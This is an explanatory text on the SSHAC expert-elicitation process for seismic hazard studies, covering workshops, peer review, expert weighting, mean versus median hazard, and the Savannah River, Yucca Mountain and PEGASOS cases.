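AE5's model is a useful test of the steps in a Level 3 study. Livermore did its work before the SSHAC process existed, so the model never went through these steps, but enough is known about the dispute to see where each would have applied. Reviewers doubted the model because it fitted eastern recordings poorly and because it adapted western data using earthquake intensity, a scale based on an earthquake's effects on people and buildings.

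A study begins with a written project plan that sets out its purpose, the reasons for choosing its SSHAC level, who will do what, the schedule and what the sponsor will receive. The review panel checks the plan. After the sponsor approves it, the organisers change it only in response to significant new information. Idaho National Laboratory (2019) prepared such a plan for a Level 3 study of its whole site, and the people who would carry out the study helped write and revise it.

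NRC also wants several technical choices settled at this stage. The sponsor's engineers have to specify the depth or type of rock at which they need shaking estimated, and the minimum earthquake magnitude to include in the calculation. Settling these choices would have removed the unequal minimum magnitudes and the site correction that only one study had made, two of the three differences that Livermore identified in 1987. The workshops are meant to address the third, the choice of ground-motion models.

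The project manager and the study's technical coordinator choose the team leaders, and both must agree to the team members each leader chooses. Candidates need technical expertise, some understanding of hazard calculations and the ability to judge models impartially. Experience of earlier SSHAC studies is desirable, but the NRC wants some newcomers on most projects so that the pool of experienced people grows. It also prefers that no single organisation dominate a team.

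A database manager then collects the published papers, maps, earthquake catalogues, recordings and unpublished reports that might matter, and gives every evaluator access. For AE5's model, this would have meant putting the western recordings, the eastern recordings and the intensity reports in one place. Any evaluator could then have checked the model's fit.

The team records both the data it relied on and the data it considered but did not use. In the central and eastern United States study, the team used tables to list each source and how much it relied on that source. A later reader can tell from such a table whether the evaluators rejected a set of recordings or never saw it.

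The sponsor may also pay for new data. Evaluators could ask for boreholes, trenches across a fault or instruments at the site, if the results will arrive before they finish the model. NRC warns that new data do not always narrow the distribution, because they may reveal that the earlier range was too small.

### Workshop 1: issues and data

At the first workshop, participants identify the questions that matter most to the hazard and the data that could be used to answer them. Before it begins, the team leaders may ask the hazard analyst, who runs the calculations, for early sensitivity results. For a study like Livermore's, these could show that the choice of ground-motion model strongly affects the upper percentiles, especially at rock sites. The evaluators would then know to concentrate on the evidence for each model.

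Resource experts present the data. One might describe the eastern recordings and how few of them came from large earthquakes or rock sites. Another might explain how historians and seismologists assign intensities to old earthquakes from damage reports. The evaluators ask how precise the data are, where the gaps are, and what other data exist.

Nobody should argue for AE5's model yet. NRC found that resource experts tend to move from presenting data to giving their own interpretations, and earth science has no sharp line between the two. For example, an intensity value is an interpretation of someone's account of earthquake damage, such as fallen chimneys. The team leader tries to postpone the debate until the next workshop but accepts that some of it will start early.

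The source and ground-motion teams usually meet separately but share a session because their models have to fit together. If the ground-motion equations use one magnitude scale and the source team estimates earthquake rates on another, the hazard calculation will be wrong even if each team's work is sound.

### Workshop 2: proponents under questioning

At the second workshop, proponents of rival models present them, one after another if possible, and then answer questions from the evaluators. The team leader may send the proponents questions beforehand. NRC suggests asking them about uncertainties, the weak points in their arguments, and how much support they think their view has in the field.

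Livermore had held no workshops where its experts could question each other about their models. At such a workshop, AE5, or someone speaking for his model, would have had to explain why intensity was a good guide for applying western data to the East. An evaluator could have asked why the model did worse against eastern recordings at low frequencies. Supporters of the other models would also have faced questions, such as how far a good fit to recordings of small earthquakes is evidence of accuracy for large ones.

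Open debate can reward confident speakers. NRC therefore tells team leaders to help proponents who need it, so that evaluators do not judge an interpretation by how well it is presented. If an important proponent cannot attend, the team leader should present that person's view and let others challenge it.

The debate does not have to produce agreement, and AE5 could be as convinced at the end as he was at the start. After hearing his reasons and his critics', the evaluators have to decide what to do with the model.

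### Building the model

The evaluators do most of this work in closed meetings between the workshops. One or two members of the review panel may watch but may not take part. The team can divide into smaller groups, but every member has to understand and endorse what each group decides.

Published models rarely supply everything a team needs, according to NRC. The evaluators could leave out AE5's model and explain why, include it as a branch, or use part of its reasoning in a model of their own. For example, they might distrust his equation but accept that the East could shake harder than the few recordings suggest, and so add a higher branch to another equation.

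Suppose, with invented numbers, that the team keeps his model as a branch with a weight of 0.1. The other models give a yearly frequency of 0.0001 for some damaging level of shaking, and his gives 0.001. The mean is 0.9 × 0.0001 + 0.1 × 0.001, or 0.00019, and his branch contributes just over half of it. Halving his weight to 0.05 lowers the mean by about a quarter, to 0.000145, so the team needs to justify the weight carefully.

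The team gives its preliminary model to the hazard analyst in a hazard input document, which lists the branches, values and weights without the arguments for them. The evaluators check the document before the analyst begins, because errors in copying a large logic tree could change the calculated hazard without anyone noticing.

### Workshop 3: the team under questioning

At the third workshop, the evaluators present their preliminary model and have to defend it. The hazard analyst shows which branches most affect the mean and the spread. The reviewers, who only observed the first two workshops, now question the team directly.

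A reviewer might ask why AE5's model has a weight of 0.1, whether the team tested it separately at low and high frequencies, or why the other branches do not already cover the possibility that he was right. The weight may be technically justified if the team can point to large earthquakes for which his intensity method performs well, but not if the team only felt uneasy about leaving him out.

NRC wants the evaluators to use sensitivity results to decide where to spend their remaining time. They must not use the results to cut off an inconvenient tail. A branch that contributes half of the mean deserves more work than one that hardly changes it, but a large contribution is no reason to remove a branch. Large regional studies may need more than one round of this feedback.

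In a Level 4 study, the experts present their separate models and question each other, but no expert has to change an answer. The facilitator looks for narrow distributions that barely overlap, because these suggest that the experts are using different evidence or assumptions.

AE5 revised his model when Livermore went back to its experts, but Livermore had also changed how it asked the questions, so it is hard to say what persuaded him.

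### From the final briefing to the closure letter

After the third workshop, the team finishes the model in one or more further meetings and sends the final hazard input document to the analyst. Sending this document locks the model. The team leaders then brief the review panel, sometimes over several days, before anyone writes the main report. If the panel finds the case for AE5's branch hard to follow, the team still has time to explain it properly.

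The report has to let a reader reproduce the calculation and trace the reason for each branch. The panel reviews the draft and separates comments that the team must address from optional suggestions. The team replies to each comment in writing and says what it changed or why it changed nothing. One round is usually enough, but the panel can ask for another.

At the end of the study, the panel writes a closure letter to the project manager, who delivers it to the sponsor with the final report. In it, the panel describes its review and says whether the study followed the SSHAC process, whether the models capture the center, body and range, and whether the documentation is complete. The study is successful only if the panel is satisfied with both the process and the technical justification.

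### What the review panel judges

The review is "participatory" because the panel is involved early. A conventional reviewer reads the finished report, and if they find that the team overlooked an important model, the team may have to repeat almost the whole study. In a study as large as Livermore's, that could mean recalculating the hazard for 69 sites.

A Level 3 panel comments on the project plan and on the list of experts for the second workshop, and it can suggest people the team has missed. During the first two workshops, its members may speak in the time set aside for observers. They also meet the project's leaders privately after each day's session, so they can raise a problem within hours. They send written comments after every workshop, and the team leaders reply in writing, so the panel can later check whether anyone dealt with the problems it raised.

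The panel reviews both the technical work and the process. In the technical review for AE5's model, the panel would check whether the team considered the relevant recordings and gave adequate reasons for its decision. In the process review, it would check whether his model got a fair hearing, whether the evaluators stayed impartial and whether the study did everything its level requires. A study can pass one review and fail the other. For example, a team might follow every step but give a poor reason for a weight, or reach a sensible weight without hearing from the model's supporters.

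NRC tells panel members to judge whether the team has justified the model, not whether they agree with it. In the invented example, a reviewer who would have given AE5's branch a weight of 0.05 should still approve 0.1 if the team's reasons are adequate. If the panel chose the weights, it would be reviewing its own decisions, and the evaluators would have to defend a model they no longer owned.

The boundary is harder to keep in a meeting than on paper. When a reviewer asks for a better justification of 0.1, the easiest response may be to lower the number. NRC expects the panel's chair to keep members from being drawn into the assessment and to leave comments made out of personal curiosity out of the formal record.

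Panel members serve as individuals and are not allowed to speak for their employers. Because few people specialise in this work, members often know the evaluators and may be collaborating with them elsewhere. The NRC considers complete separation unrealistic and advises everyone to disclose possible conflicts at the start. The sponsor appoints the project manager, who selects the panel's chair, and the two of them select the other members. The panel's independence therefore depends heavily on its members.

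### Precautions against anchoring and overconfidence

The procedure itself provides some protection against bias. Evaluators see models they would not have chosen to read, and they have to give reasons to people who may disagree. Team leaders also warn evaluators about overconfidence and anchoring at the first workshop and again at the second, just before work on building the model starts. The chair of the review panel gives the reviewers the same warning.

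NRC lists further biases. People may give too much weight to a recent or dramatic earthquake, or believe a sequence of events because it makes a good story. They may also forget to state a condition their answer depends on. For example, a geologist could give a low probability for a large earthquake without saying that they assumed two faults never rupture together. The leader can uncover this by asking for every assumption behind the number.

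For the first workshop, the analyst divides the early hazard results by those of a reference case to keep the evaluators from anchoring on them. Suppose, at a yearly frequency of one in ten thousand, a reference model gives shaking of 0.30 g and another model gives 0.45 g. The evaluators would see 1.0 and 1.5. They would learn that the second model raises the shaking by half, but not whether either value would be a problem for the plant's design. The analyst still shows the yearly frequency, because a model may matter only for very rare shaking.

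NRC recommends showing the real values by the third workshop, which can help the evaluators finish their models. But if the sponsor has already chosen a reactor design, NRC wants neither the evaluators nor the hazard analysts to know the numerical results in the middle of the project. NRC does not explain how analysts could run the calculations without seeing the results, or how this restriction fits with its advice for the third workshop. A project whose sponsor has already chosen a design would have to resolve both questions in its plan.

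Evaluators can also anchor on their own preliminary model. NRC advises teams not to write up that model in detail, since people who have spent weeks documenting a weight of 0.1 may be reluctant to change it. Teams should also feel free to depart from earlier studies of the same site.

### When to replace, revise or refine a study

Any study can go out of date if scientists record new earthquakes, discover a fault or develop a better ground-motion model. The US Department of Energy requires a check of the hazard studies for its nuclear facilities at least every ten years.

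The NRC's method starts with a new Level 1 study using current evidence. A small team compares this with the old study to see whether the data, the inputs or the mean hazard have changed, and whether the old technical arguments still hold. The team also compares the new hazard with the plant's design and with safety targets. The arguments need a separate check because errors in the old study can cancel out. If one new model raises the estimated rate of earthquakes and another lowers the estimated shaking from each one, the hazard may stay the same even though much of the old reasoning fails.

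The comparison can lead to different kinds of update:

- Replace the whole study if many parts of the model have changed, or if the changes greatly affect the hazard or the credibility of the reasoning. For a nuclear plant, the new study should be at Level 3 or 4.
- Revise only the affected parts if the rest remains defensible. A longer earthquake catalogue might require new recurrence rates but no change to the ground-motion model. Level 2 is enough for small revisions, and Level 3 suits larger ones.
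- Refine a regional study to fit one site, for example by adding details of a nearby fault or the local rock. This can be a Level 2 or Level 3 study.

A misprint or other nontechnical error needs only a documented correction. If the old study still captures the center, body and range, its owner can keep using it.

NRC sets no numerical threshold for a significant change, so the decision to update is an expert judgment. A small team does the first check and may not consult any outside experts. It can recalculate the hazard from published work, but it may miss an unpublished model or an objection that someone would have raised in a workshop. Its review panel, which may have only two members, would have to notice the omission.

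## Combining estimates that differ by factors of ten or more

After the evaluators finalise their logic tree, the hazard analyst calculates an annual frequency for each path at each strength of shaking. Engineers can't design for thousands of different frequencies, so the analyst has to summarise them. The choice of summary hardly matters if the frequencies are within a factor of two of each other, but if they differ by factors of ten or more, two common summaries of the same tree can differ by a factor of ten.

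The mean over a logic tree is

λ̄ = Σₖ wₖ λₖ

where wₖ is the weight of path k and λₖ is its annual frequency.

Suppose a logic tree has three paths, with frequencies of 1 in a million, 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 1,000 a year and weights of 0.45, 0.45 and 0.10. The mean is 0.45 × 0.000001 + 0.45 × 0.00001 + 0.10 × 0.001 = 0.000105, or 1.05 in 10,000. The median is 1 in 100,000, because the lowest path has 45% of the weight and the lowest two together have 90%. The geometric mean averages the logarithms of the frequencies and converts the result back. Here the weighted average exponent is 0.45 × (−6) + 0.45 × (−5) + 0.10 × (−3) = −5.25, which gives 5.6 in a million.

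The mean is therefore ten times the median and nearly nineteen times the geometric mean. The top path has a tenth of the weight but accounts for 95% of the mean. If the team halves that path's weight to 0.05 and splits the rest equally between the other two, the mean nearly halves and the median does not change. The table shows this change and two others, all in events per million years.

| Tree | Mean | Median | Geometric mean |
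|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 105.0 | 10 | 5.6 |
| Top path's weight halved | 55.2 | 10 | 4.2 |
| Lowest path cut from 1 in a million to 1 in a billion | 104.5 | 10 | 0.25 |
| Weight of 0.06 moved from the middle path to the lowest | 104.4 | 1 | 4.9 |

The geometric mean is very sensitive to low estimates, and a single path with a frequency of zero would make it zero. Lowering one path's estimate from 1 in a million to 1 in a billion cuts the geometric mean by a factor of 22, though nobody would build a plant differently because of that change. The median does not depend on how extreme the highest and lowest estimates are, but in a tree with few paths it can change by a factor of ten when a little weight moves across the midpoint.

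### The gap between the mean and the median

A full study has far more paths, and their frequencies often form something like a bell curve when an analyst plots them on a logarithmic scale. This is a lognormal distribution. Livermore found that its own hazard results were generally close to one, according to DOE (1992). For a lognormal distribution,

mean = median × exp(σ²/2)

where σ is the standard deviation of the natural logarithm of the frequency. If one standard deviation is a factor of ten, σ is 2.30 and the mean is about 14 times the median. The mean lies σ/2, or 1.15, standard deviations above the median, which puts it near the 87.5th percentile.

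| One standard deviation | Mean divided by median | Percentile of the mean | Top share of the distribution that supplies half the mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factor of 2 | 1.3 | 64th | 24% |
| Factor of 3 | 1.8 | 71st | 14% |
| Factor of 10 | 14 | 87.5th | 1.1% |
| Factor of 30 | 325 | 96th | 0.03% |

The gap grows quickly because σ is squared. Experts who become less sure can raise the mean many times over without changing their best estimates. When σ corresponds to a factor of 30, half of the mean comes from the top 0.03% of the distribution, and few experts could say much to justify the shape of that part.

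### Twenty-one curves at Savannah River

Livermore's results for the Savannah River Site came from 2,750 hazard curves. Jack Benjamin and Associates, the consultants who examined them, found that the highest 21 curves, or 0.8% of the total, accounted for about half of the mean. A lognormal distribution with a standard deviation of a factor of ten would produce a similar result.

The highest curve supplied 13% of the mean. According to DOE's *Jack Benjamin and Associates Summary Issues* (1992), it gave a 1 in 7.6 chance each year of shaking above 0.25 g, or roughly one such earthquake every eight years. DOE thought this extremely high, given the region's earthquake history. If each curve has an equal weight of 1/2,750, this one adds 0.000048 a year to the mean. Even if the other 2,749 curves were all zero, the mean would still imply such shaking about once in 21,000 years.

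Some experts gave ranges wide enough to produce curves like this. According to DOE, one Livermore seismicity expert put the average time between earthquakes above magnitude 5 at Charleston at anywhere from 20 days to 2,290 years, a difference of a factor of about 42,000. At the short end, Charleston would have 18 such earthquakes a year, which residents' experience rules out. Even with a weight of 1%, the 20-day value adds 0.18 earthquakes a year to the mean rate, or one every five and a half years.

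It isn't clear that anyone believed the extreme values. Risk Engineering, another consulting firm, concluded that Livermore had given its experts too little feedback to compare their answers with the historical record. Jack Benjamin and Associates also suspected that converting some recurrence estimates from earthquake intensity to magnitude had produced too many earthquakes, or too many large ones.

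According to DOE's *Seismic Working Group Meeting of March 11, 1991* (1992), the department's working group on seismic hazard met the investigators and concluded that neither the Livermore mean nor the EPRI mean should be the design curve for DOE facilities, or the only curve in a risk assessment. The group doubted that curves above about the 85th percentile described realistic seismicity, and Livermore's mean generally lay above that level. It acknowledged that this view was controversial.

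The group thought EPRI's mean might instead be too low. McGuire had compared some of the EPRI teams' inputs with past earthquakes and suggested that those inputs might be too low. Risk Engineering recommended leaving out the Dames and Moore team's model at Savannah River, partly because the team had given the zone around the site a low probability of being active. It also recommended leaving out AE5's ground-motion model.

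Livermore's draft revision lowered the mean at Savannah River by a factor of about eight at 0.20 g. This supports the group's distrust of the upper tail, although several inputs had changed at once.

### The case for the mean

Despite this experience, the mean has strong support among hazard analysts. *The Case for Using Mean Seismic Hazard* argues that anyone who needs a single hazard curve for a decision should always choose the mean over a percentile. It appeals to modern interpretations of probability and to how safety goals and cost-benefit analyses already work.

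The three-path tree illustrates the cost-benefit argument. Suppose the earthquake would cause $1 billion of damage. The expected loss is $1,000 a year on the lowest path, $10,000 on the middle one and $1 million on the top one. The probability-weighted average is about $105,000 a year, which is the mean frequency times the damage. An owner who used the median would put the loss at $10,000 a year and refuse to spend $50,000 a year on preventing it. Owners who did this at many plants would lose money on average, if the weights were sound.

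Unlike medians, means can also be added across sites to give an expected total. If a regulator oversees 50 plants, the expected number of damaging earthquakes per year across all of them is the sum of the 50 means, even when the same scientific uncertainty affects every plant.

Another argument is that analysts can draw the boundary between randomness and uncertainty in different places. The National Academies panel compared a model in which earthquakes strike at random across an area with one that contains an uncertain number of faults in uncertain positions. When little is known about the faults, both models give about the same mean hazard curve, but their percentile curves differ greatly.

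In an invented example, one analyst treats damaging earthquakes as random events with a frequency of 0.0001 a year. Another thinks there is a 10% chance that an active fault produces them with a frequency of 0.001 a year, and a 90% chance that there is no fault. Both analysts have a mean of 0.0001, so they would accept the same odds on an earthquake next year. But the first analyst's median is 0.0001 and the second's is zero. Under a rule that used the median, the second analyst could ignore the earthquake altogether.

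These arguments assume that the distribution represents what the experts believe about the evidence, which the DOE group doubted at Savannah River. If the highest curves come from conversion errors or careless ranges, correcting them is better than switching to the median, which would also discard a tail that the experts could defend. But corrections take time and access to the experts, and a government department with two finished studies may have neither. An owner who wants to rely on a mean can still check what share of it comes from the top 1% of curves, and then read the reasons for the branches that produced them.

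### One tree, or an average of several

In a Level 3 study, the mean follows from the weights that the team agreed on. Agreeing on weights may be easier than agreeing on a single model. Budnitz and colleagues reported that in the SSHAC committee's workshops on ground motion, even after long discussion, the experts differed about which model they would use if they could have only one. But when asked to weight the whole range of models, they gave remarkably similar weights. The committee also warned that a group's consensus can come from negotiation and strong personalities, and that people who concentrate on what they agree about may understate the uncertainty.

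In a Level 4 study with n experts, the usual method gives each expert's tree a weight of 1/n. The combined mean is then the plain average of the experts' means, so one tree with a very high mean can dominate it. Budnitz and colleagues had seen one expert's indefensibly high probability outweigh everyone else's. They thought the result was one that nobody, including that expert, would consider representative of the field.

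How much this matters depends on what the organisers asked the experts to do. Suppose two models estimate the yearly chance of some damaging level of shaking. The low model gives 1 in 100,000, and the high model, which only one of five experts prefers, gives 1 in 1,000. The table compares four ways to combine the experts' views, using invented weights.

| Method | Weight on the high model | Mean frequency |
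|---|---|---|
| Each expert backs one model, with equal weights across experts | 0.20 | 0.000208 |
| Each expert weighs both models (0.02, 0.02, 0.05, 0.05 and 0.20 on the high one), with equal weights across experts | 0.068 | 0.000077 |
| A Level 3 team discusses both models and agrees on 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.000060 |
| The facilitator counts the high model's supporters as one in a hundred specialists | 0.01 | 0.000020 |

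The median is 1 in 100,000 in every case, but the means span a factor of ten, even though the earthquakes are the same. When the five experts each evaluate both models instead of championing one, the mean falls by almost two thirds, so separating proponents from evaluators directly affects the result. Two competent studies of the same evidence could therefore report quite different means, and a reader would need the weights to find out why.

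Equal weights are practical because the facilitator doesn't have to work out unequal ones or name the best expert, a choice that would be awkward to defend to a regulator. But Budnitz and colleagues thought equal weights made sense only if the experts were equally credible and were either fully independent of one another or equally dependent on shared data and models. Full independence is almost impossible for people in one field. The workshops and the common database are meant to make the experts equally dependent.

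Because the committee wanted to represent the whole informed community, it also required the panel to be a fair sample of that community. It imagined adding colleagues to the panel. Suppose that one member of a panel of five insists on a model that nobody else would support, and that the other four hold common views. If four more specialists joined, they would double the support for each of the common views but add none for the lone expert's model, so his weight should be one ninth instead of one fifth.

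The committee applied this idea to outliers, whom it defined as experts whose answers are far from everyone else's and who can't support them with solid data or reasoning. In one past study, an expert was certain that earthquakes of intensity XII, the top of the scale, would occur throughout a region of the United States. On a panel of five, his view received a fifth of the weight, and the facilitator could not reduce this without overruling him on the science. But Budnitz and colleagues wrote in 1998 that even the expert might agree that he was the only one among a hundred specialists who held this view. The facilitator could then give it a weight of one in a hundred.

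This solution fits less well with the later target of technically defensible interpretations, under which the facilitator would ask the expert for evidence instead of counting his supporters. Even a weight of 0.01 would be too high if he had no evidence, but it could be far too low if he had good evidence that his colleagues had overlooked. The mean would then be too low, by the same arithmetic that made Livermore's mean too high.

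A facilitator can also abandon fixed weights. The committee described two experts whose distributions differed because one found a piece of evidence convincing and the other thought it irrelevant. With equal weights, the combined curve would run halfway between theirs at every value, whatever their reasons. A facilitator who had studied those reasons might decide that the evidence was probably irrelevant at very low values but somewhat informative at moderate ones. The facilitator would then draw a new curve, show it to both experts, adjust it in light of their objections, and publish all the curves with the arguments.

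NRC is referring to this sort of judgment when it says that the SSHAC process integrates experts' assessments instead of aggregating them. Integration uses more of the available information than an average does, but it also gives the facilitator considerable power. The committee still preferred explicit numerical weights where they were feasible. Explicit weights let readers compare the evaluations directly, and experts who have to state them are less likely to offer extreme answers that they can't defend.

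### Weighting experts by their test results

Roger Cooke, a mathematician at Delft University of Technology, proposed a different solution in 1991. In his method, called the classical model, the analyst asks the experts test questions from their field, to which the analyst knows or will soon learn the answers. Each expert's score on these questions determines how much weight their estimates get on the real ones.

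For each question, an expert gives a 5th, a 50th and a 95th percentile. If the expert judges uncertainty well, the true answer should fall below the 5th percentile 5% of the time, between the 5th and 50th 45% of the time, between the 50th and 95th another 45%, and above the 95th the remaining 5%. With twenty questions, the ideal counts are 1, 9, 9 and 1. The analyst measures how far the real proportions s are from the ideal proportions p with

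I(s, p) = Σ sᵢ ln(sᵢ/pᵢ)

and calculates 2nI, where n is the number of questions. The calibration score is the probability that a well-calibrated expert would do at least this badly by chance, which the analyst reads from a chi-square distribution with three degrees of freedom.

Suppose Anna's counts are 2, 8, 8 and 2. Her 90% ranges contained the truth 16 times out of 20, slightly less often than the expected 18. Her 2nI is 1.8 and her score is about 0.62. Ben's counts are 5, 5, 5 and 5, so his ranges missed the truth half the time. His 2nI is 20.4 and his score is about 0.00014.

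A second score, for informativeness, is higher for narrower distributions. It is needed because anyone can capture the true value by giving enormous ranges. The analyst multiplies the two scores to get an expert's weight, and can set the weight to zero if the calibration score falls below a cut-off. Informativeness scores usually differ between experts by a small factor, while calibration scores differ by factors of hundreds or thousands, so narrow distributions can't make up for poor calibration. If Ben's informativeness score is 2.5 and Anna's is 1.5, Anna still gets more than 99.9% of the weight.

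Colson and Cooke tested the method on 33 professional studies carried out between 2006 and March 2015. Weighting experts by their test scores outperformed weighting them equally in all but one study. This result is weaker because Cooke was evaluating his own method and the researchers judged the combinations on the same questions that had determined the weights. A fairer test would compare the combined forecasts with what later happened, but Colson and Cooke noted that this is rarely possible. Analysts often instead set the weights with some of the test questions and check the result on the others. These checks have also tended to favour test-based weights, though specialists still disagree about the size of the gain.

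Budnitz and colleagues listed Cooke's 1991 book among the sources of their approach, but they did not adopt his weights. The objections in the main text of their report apply to mathematical formulas in general. They granted that a formula is transparent and easy to check, and that it lets an analyst see how each assumption affects the result. But they thought that existing formulas left out too many important factors, and that sponsors should not commit to one before knowing how the experts would interact. The National Academies panel was similarly cautious, writing that judgmental rules for combining experts' estimates might be at least as valid as quantitative ones and advising readers to treat the formulas in the committee's appendix as examples.

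Most of the evidence on Cooke's method dates from after 1997, so the committee could not have considered it. His method also addresses one of the committee's worries, because analysts can use test results instead of reputation to decide who the best expert is.

The remaining difficulty is that the test questions may not resemble the real ones. An analyst can check a seismologist's estimate of the shaking recorded in a particular earthquake, but nobody can check an estimate of shaking that occurs once in 100,000 years, or the right weight for a ground-motion model. An expert who is well calibrated on recorded earthquakes may have no special insight into the far tail, which determines most of the mean.

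Earthquake scientists in New Zealand used Cooke's method to weight forecasting models for Christchurch after the earthquakes of 2010 and 2011. One expert received nearly all the weight, and the organisers doubted that the test questions represented the real ones well. In later studies, they made the weights more equal. A combination that consists almost entirely of one person's view is also hard to reconcile with SSHAC's aim of representing the range of defensible interpretations.

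The same scientists also showed the experts their test scores during the workshop, before the final answers. Many experts discovered that the truth lay outside their ranges, even for questions about their own data, and gave wider ranges on the real questions. The organisers had not formally tested this effect. Showing experts their scores would still suit a SSHAC study, where the main precaution against overconfidence is to warn people about it. However, the scores would then be a poorer basis for weights, because they measure how well the experts judged before they learned from the test.

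### Sensitivity analysis

Whichever method they choose, the evaluators need to know which disagreements matter. To find out, the hazard analyst fixes one input at each of its possible values in turn, recalculates the hazard, and compares the results.

A facilitator can use these calculations to avoid needless arguments. Budnitz and colleagues saw no reason to reduce an expert's weight if doing so would hardly change the result, as is usually true when the expert's hazard estimate is below average. Suppose four experts each give 1 in 100,000 a year. A fifth estimate of 1 in 100 million lowers the average by only about 20%, while a fifth estimate of 1 in 1,000 raises it to about 21 times the other four experts' figure.

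A team that follows this advice too closely may question only the high estimates, which would remove errors that raise the mean and leave errors that lower it. It would miss errors like that of the EPRI team that gave the zone around Savannah River a low probability of activity. One such error among many experts has little effect on the mean, but several could pull it well below what the evidence supports.

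Sensitivity analysis can also guide research. For example, a hazard estimate might depend on three independent inputs, each of which multiplies the frequency. For each input, the team gives a 50% chance that its central value is right, a 25% chance that the frequency should be higher by a certain factor, and a 25% chance that it should be lower by the same factor. On a logarithmic scale, the variances (the squares of the standard deviations) of independent inputs add up, so the analyst can calculate how much each input contributes to the spread. One standard deviation of the total is a factor of 6.2.

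| Input | Factor in each direction | Share of the variance | Standard deviation if research settled this input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earthquake rate | 10 | 79% | Factor of 2.3 |
| Ground motion | 3 | 18% | Factor of 5.2 |
| Largest magnitude | 1.5 | 2% | Factor of 6.1 |

Years of work on the largest magnitude would barely narrow this distribution. The sponsor should instead pay for research on the earthquake rate, perhaps by digging trenches to date past earthquakes, unless that research is impractical or far more expensive.

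The sponsor can expect the research to reduce the spread of the estimates, but not the mean hazard. With all three uncertainties included, the mean is 4.2 times the central estimate. If the trenches confirm the central rate, the mean falls to 1.4 times that estimate, and if they support the low rate, it falls to 0.14 times. But there is a 25% chance that they support the high rate, which would raise the mean to 13.9 times. The probability-weighted average of the three outcomes is 4.2 times the central estimate, the same as before the research. If a team expects research to lower the mean, the weights in its tree are wrong.

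The NRC recommends using the process to choose which data to collect, and using expert judgment only for the uncertainty that remains. The organisers of a Level 3 study for a proposed nuclear plant at Thyspunt, South Africa, planned and prioritised new fieldwork around the uncertainties that most affected the hazard estimate. In Switzerland, the PEGASOS study had found large uncertainties in site response and, to a lesser extent, in ground motion. A follow-up project began in 2008 to add new measurements of the ground beneath the four Swiss nuclear plants in the study, and newer ground-motion models.

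The analyst has to vary linked inputs together, such as the a and b values. Even then, a sensitivity analysis covers only the branches in the tree. If every evaluator has overlooked a fault, the analysis will attribute none of the spread to it, and the sponsor will fund other research instead.

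## Judging whether a study succeeded

A team can follow every rule of the SSHAC process and still get the hazard wrong. No quantitative test can prove that a study has captured the center, body and range, so people judge a study by whether the team followed the correct procedure, whether the regulator accepted the results, whether the results stay stable when someone repeats or updates the study, and whether the estimates agree with what later happens.

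In 2012, the NRC listed more accurate and consistent hazard estimates as its first aim, followed by transparent documentation, greater regulatory assurance and longer-lasting results. SSHAC studies have done best on procedure, which a review panel must certify before a study can end. US regulators have relied on the results, but the Swiss regulator rejected the results of one large study. There is little evidence on how long results last, but it is fairly encouraging. Nobody has checked a study's estimates of very rare events against the events themselves, and doing so is impossible for a single site.

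### Ten volcano experts at Yucca Mountain

The US government planned to bury high-level radioactive waste under Yucca Mountain in Nevada. One danger was that a dike, a sheet of magma rising through cracks in the rock, would cut through the repository. In 1996 ten experts estimated how often this would happen. Budnitz and colleagues later cited this volcanic study as an application of their method.

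Each expert built a logic tree whose branches covered questions such as how far back to count eruptions, how many volcanoes lay hidden under sediment, and how far a dike could extend. For each path through the tree, analysts divided the region into squares one kilometre wide. They multiplied the yearly rate of volcanic events in each square by the chance that a dike from there would reach the repository, and added up the results.

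The table gives the experts' estimates from *Probabilistic Volcanic Hazard Analysis for Yucca Mountain, Nevada*, converted to dikes through the repository per billion years.

| Expert | Mean | 5th to 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| Duffield | 1.6 | 0.087 to 4.3 |
| McBirney | 4.3 | 0.69 to 18 |
| Walker | 5.8 | 0.97 to 15 |
| Kuntz | 9.9 | 0.32 to 31 |
| Crowe | 11 | 0.74 to 35 |
| Carlson | 14 | 1.0 to 45 |
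| Sheridan | 18 | 2.9 to 47 |
| Fisher | 18 | 3.4 to 41 |
| Hackett | 30 | 5.6 to 78 |
| Thompson | 33 | 7.2 to 74 |
| All ten, with equal weights | 15 | 0.54 to 49 |

The combined mean is about 1 in 67 million a year. Thompson's mean is about twenty times Duffield's, mainly because Duffield relied on the most recent eruptions and expected future ones to stay in Crater Flat, a volcanic area near the site. But the experts' ranges overlap heavily, and only Duffield's excludes the combined mean. Differences between experts made up about a third of the total variance. The rest was each expert's own uncertainty, and the largest part of that came from estimating an eruption rate from very few eruptions.

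The analysts wanted to know how much the result depended on their choice of experts, so they recalculated it for every possible smaller panel drawn from the ten. With more than five members, the mean did not vary much. The five experts with the lowest means in the table would have averaged 6.5, and the five with the highest would have averaged 22.6. The analysts also simulated 1,000 new panels by drawing ten names at random from the original ten, with repeats allowed. Judging from the means in the table, about nine in ten such panels would have a combined mean between 10 and 20. The analysts concluded that repeating the study would probably not give a significantly different result.

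That conclusion assumes the ten were typical of all qualified experts. They also worked from the same data in the same project, so reshuffling their answers can't reveal a mistake they all made.

An update to the study gave a better test. An aerial magnetic survey completed in 1999 suggested that more volcanoes might be buried near the mountain than the experts had allowed for. A new expert assessment began in 2004, and by 2006 the project had drilled into buried volcanic rock and found that most of it was more than five million years old. Younger volcanoes had erupted only to the south and west of the mountain.

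*The impact of new data on an expert elicitation of the probability* (2008) reports new 5th and 95th percentiles of about 0.6 and 100 per billion years. The upper limit doubled, the mean rose slightly and the median fell slightly. The extra fieldwork did not narrow the range because the experts considered a broader set of models, partly because of the new data.

The committee said it would consider its method successful if separate groups got results that overlapped within their uncertainty bands. The two Yucca Mountain studies meet this standard, but such wide bands make it easy to meet. The 1996 band covers a factor of about 90, so a second study could have put the hazard ten times higher and still overlapped with the first. Douglas (2023) raised the same difficulty for earthquakes. New hazard models routinely differ from old ones, and it is hard to say which differences are significant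 when all the models are so uncertain.

### PEGASOS and the dispute over its results

In 1998 the Swiss nuclear regulator, then called HSK, decided that the country's nuclear plants needed new earthquake hazard estimates and asked for a Level 4 study. The operators commissioned one, called PEGASOS, for their four sites at Beznau, Gösgen, Leibstadt and Mühleberg.

Four groups of three experts each built a model of the earthquake sources. Musson, Sellami and Brüstle made up one of these groups, and their paper, *Preparing a seismic hazard model for Switzerland*, reports that each group also had to consider the range of opinion in the wider scientific community. Five experts worked separately on ground motion, and others on how the soil at each site would alter the shaking. HSK appointed its own team to do the participatory peer review.

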